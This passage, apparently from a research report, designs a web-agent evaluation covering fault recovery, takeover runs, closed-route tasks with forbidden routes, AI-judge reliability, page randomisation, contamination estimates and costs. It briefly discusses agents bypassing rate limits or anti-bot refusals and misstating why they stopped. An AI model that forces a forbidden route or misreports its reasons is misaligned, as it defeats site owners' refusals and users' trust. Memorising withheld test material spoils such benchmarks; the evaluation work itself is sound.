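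Scoring by another AI model is riskier, particularly when successes are rare. Hu and colleagues checked their AI judge against human reviewers on 245 takeover runs. The judge and the reviewers each passed 29 runs, but only 22 of these were the same, so the reviewers had failed about a quarter of the recoveries that the judge counted. *PrimBench*, a set of 519 web tasks with 530 altered versions, avoids this problem by scoring runs against the server's state with fixed rules. Scoring correct stops still requires a human reader or a well-checked judge, because the server's state can't show whether the agent gave the user the real reason for stopping.

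People should attempt a sample of the faulted, closed-route and takeover runs, with the same screenshots and history as the agent, mainly to find broken tasks. If a fault makes a task impossible, an agent that gives up has done the right thing, but the tester would wrongly record a failure to recover. If people complete every task in a random sample of 60 faulted tasks, it is likely that no more than about 5% of all the faulted tasks are impossible. On closed-route tasks, people may find a permitted route that the tester overlooked.

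The human recovery rate also provides a baseline for the agents' scores. An agent that repairs 30% of failures is doing well if people repair 35%, but badly if they repair 95%.

### Changing the website in a controlled way

Agents soon become familiar with a fixed set of copied websites, so the pages need to change between rounds. ChangeSurf, an untested proposal by Chojecki, would give the agent a fixed goal, such as making a reservation or submitting a form with several steps, and change the site between attempts. A program randomly chooses the layout, field names and order of the steps. It can rename labels, rearrange the page code or insert an extra screen.

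Each ChangeSurf task's label gives its family, random seed and place in a schedule of changes. The agent has no access to the schedule, and the tester releases the seeds only after the evaluation. Agents must submit a full browser record and may not use instructions written for a particular seed.

ChangeSurf would need one correction for use in a safety test. Its list of changes includes rate limits and other anti-bot measures, apart from CAPTCHAs, and it treats these as obstacles, but on a real website they may be a deliberate refusal. The proposed design would put them in the closed-route runs unless the site's rules permit the agent to continue, for example after a waiting period.

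Working software already exists for part of this test. *WebPageBench* (2026) turns 25 tasks into 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control, such as the way a user picks a date. The prompt and the conditions for success stay the same, so a lower score on a variant suggests that the changed control caused the drop. The page reports each completed action to the scoring program in a standard form, so the scorer keeps working when the page design changes. The pages and prompts are in Russian, so an agent's results may differ on English sites. Ishmam and Marino reduce the resources needed for variants by running one small server for each site and swapping only its visible pages.

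Controlled changes can also test for prior exposure. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses matched versions of each task to examine whether procedures an agent learned on a website remain useful after the site changes. If an agent does well on a published layout and badly on an equally difficult new one, it may have learned the layout rather than the task.

### Estimating prior exposure to faults

The gap between published and withheld faults gives a first estimate of how much an agent relies on remembered repairs. In the invented example, the gap is 20 points for Agent A and 4 for Agent B. But the withheld faults may simply be harder, so the tester needs a reference agent that has had no special practice on either kind. The estimate is then

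$$E = (K_a - W_a) - (K_r - W_r),$$

where $K$ and $W$ are success kept under published and withheld faults, $a$ is the agent under test and $r$ is the reference. Chojecki suggests a similar subtraction for a different purpose, to separate an agent's own improvement from changes that also affect a frozen copy of it.

If the reference agent loses 5 points on the withheld faults, Agent A's estimated advantage from exposure is 15 points. If the reference agent also completed 140 tasks, and each agent's results with the two faults differ on a third of them, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. So 200 tasks are barely enough to show that Agent A has any advantage from exposure.

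The choice of reference is the weakest part of the method. A small model that the researchers trained themselves has a known training history, but it may have more trouble with new faults for reasons unrelated to exposure. An older commercial model is closer in ability, but nobody outside the company knows exactly what it was trained on. Human results on both kinds of fault provide a useful second reference. If people also do much worse on the withheld family of faults, its difficulty probably explains a large part of the gap.

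The method estimates only the extra advantage on the published families, so a low estimate doesn't rule out prior exposure.

### What to publish and what to withhold

What the tester publishes should depend mainly on whether the next round will use the same material.

| Publish with the results | Withhold until retirement |
|---|---|
| Definitions of all measures and the scoring rules | Current tasks and website data |
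| Prompts, harness, step budgets and memory limits | Random seeds for page changes and fault timing |
| Numerators and denominators for every rate | Withheld fault families |
| Mix of models behind the shared failures | Failed runs with their errors labelled |
| Human results and known scoring errors | Closed-route tasks and their forbidden routes |
| A complete set of retired tasks | |

An independent body can hold the withheld material and rerun a sample of the tests. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files before testing, so others can verify that nobody changed the tasks after seeing the results.

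Unless a hosted model's developer agrees not to keep records of the test, the tester can safely withhold a fault family for only one round and should then move it to the published group. Keeping perhaps a third of the tasks from one round to the next would allow comparisons over time. If an agent improves on the old tasks but not the new ones, the improvement may come from prior exposure.

### What the design would cost

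Testing one agent with all these parts takes 2,200 runs. The ordinary level takes 1,200, made up of 1,000 runs of the 200 tasks plus 200 takeovers. The strongest level adds another 1,000 because it repeats everything except the closed-route runs. Hints and extra budgets or memory sizes would add more runs, though a tester could try them on a sample.

Hu and colleagues spent about $20,000 on access to commercial models but don't break the sum down. Their three leading models alone made 1,149 takeover runs and, at three runs per task, 1,656 clean runs on the main benchmark. Dividing the whole sum by these 2,805 runs gives about $7 each. The true average was probably lower, because the money also paid for AI judges, two other benchmarks and some of the training examples.

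At $7 per run, the design would cost about $15,000 per agent, or about $46,000 if every run were done three times. A more expensive model or longer tasks could easily double this.

Human work adds a cost shared across all the agents. If finding and labeling the error in a failed run takes an hour, and a second person spends an hour checking each of 30% of the runs, the 200 shared failures would take 260 hours. Having people make 180 attempts, at half an hour each, would add 90 hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, the total is $14,000.

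These figures exclude the cost of building the private websites and inventing new families of fault, which could well exceed the rest. A tester with less money could first drop the repeats, since they add the least information, and then the strongest elicitation level for agents that already recover well at the ordinary one. Using fewer tasks would also save money, but with 50 tasks the interval around a recovery rate of 30% would be about 19% to 44%.
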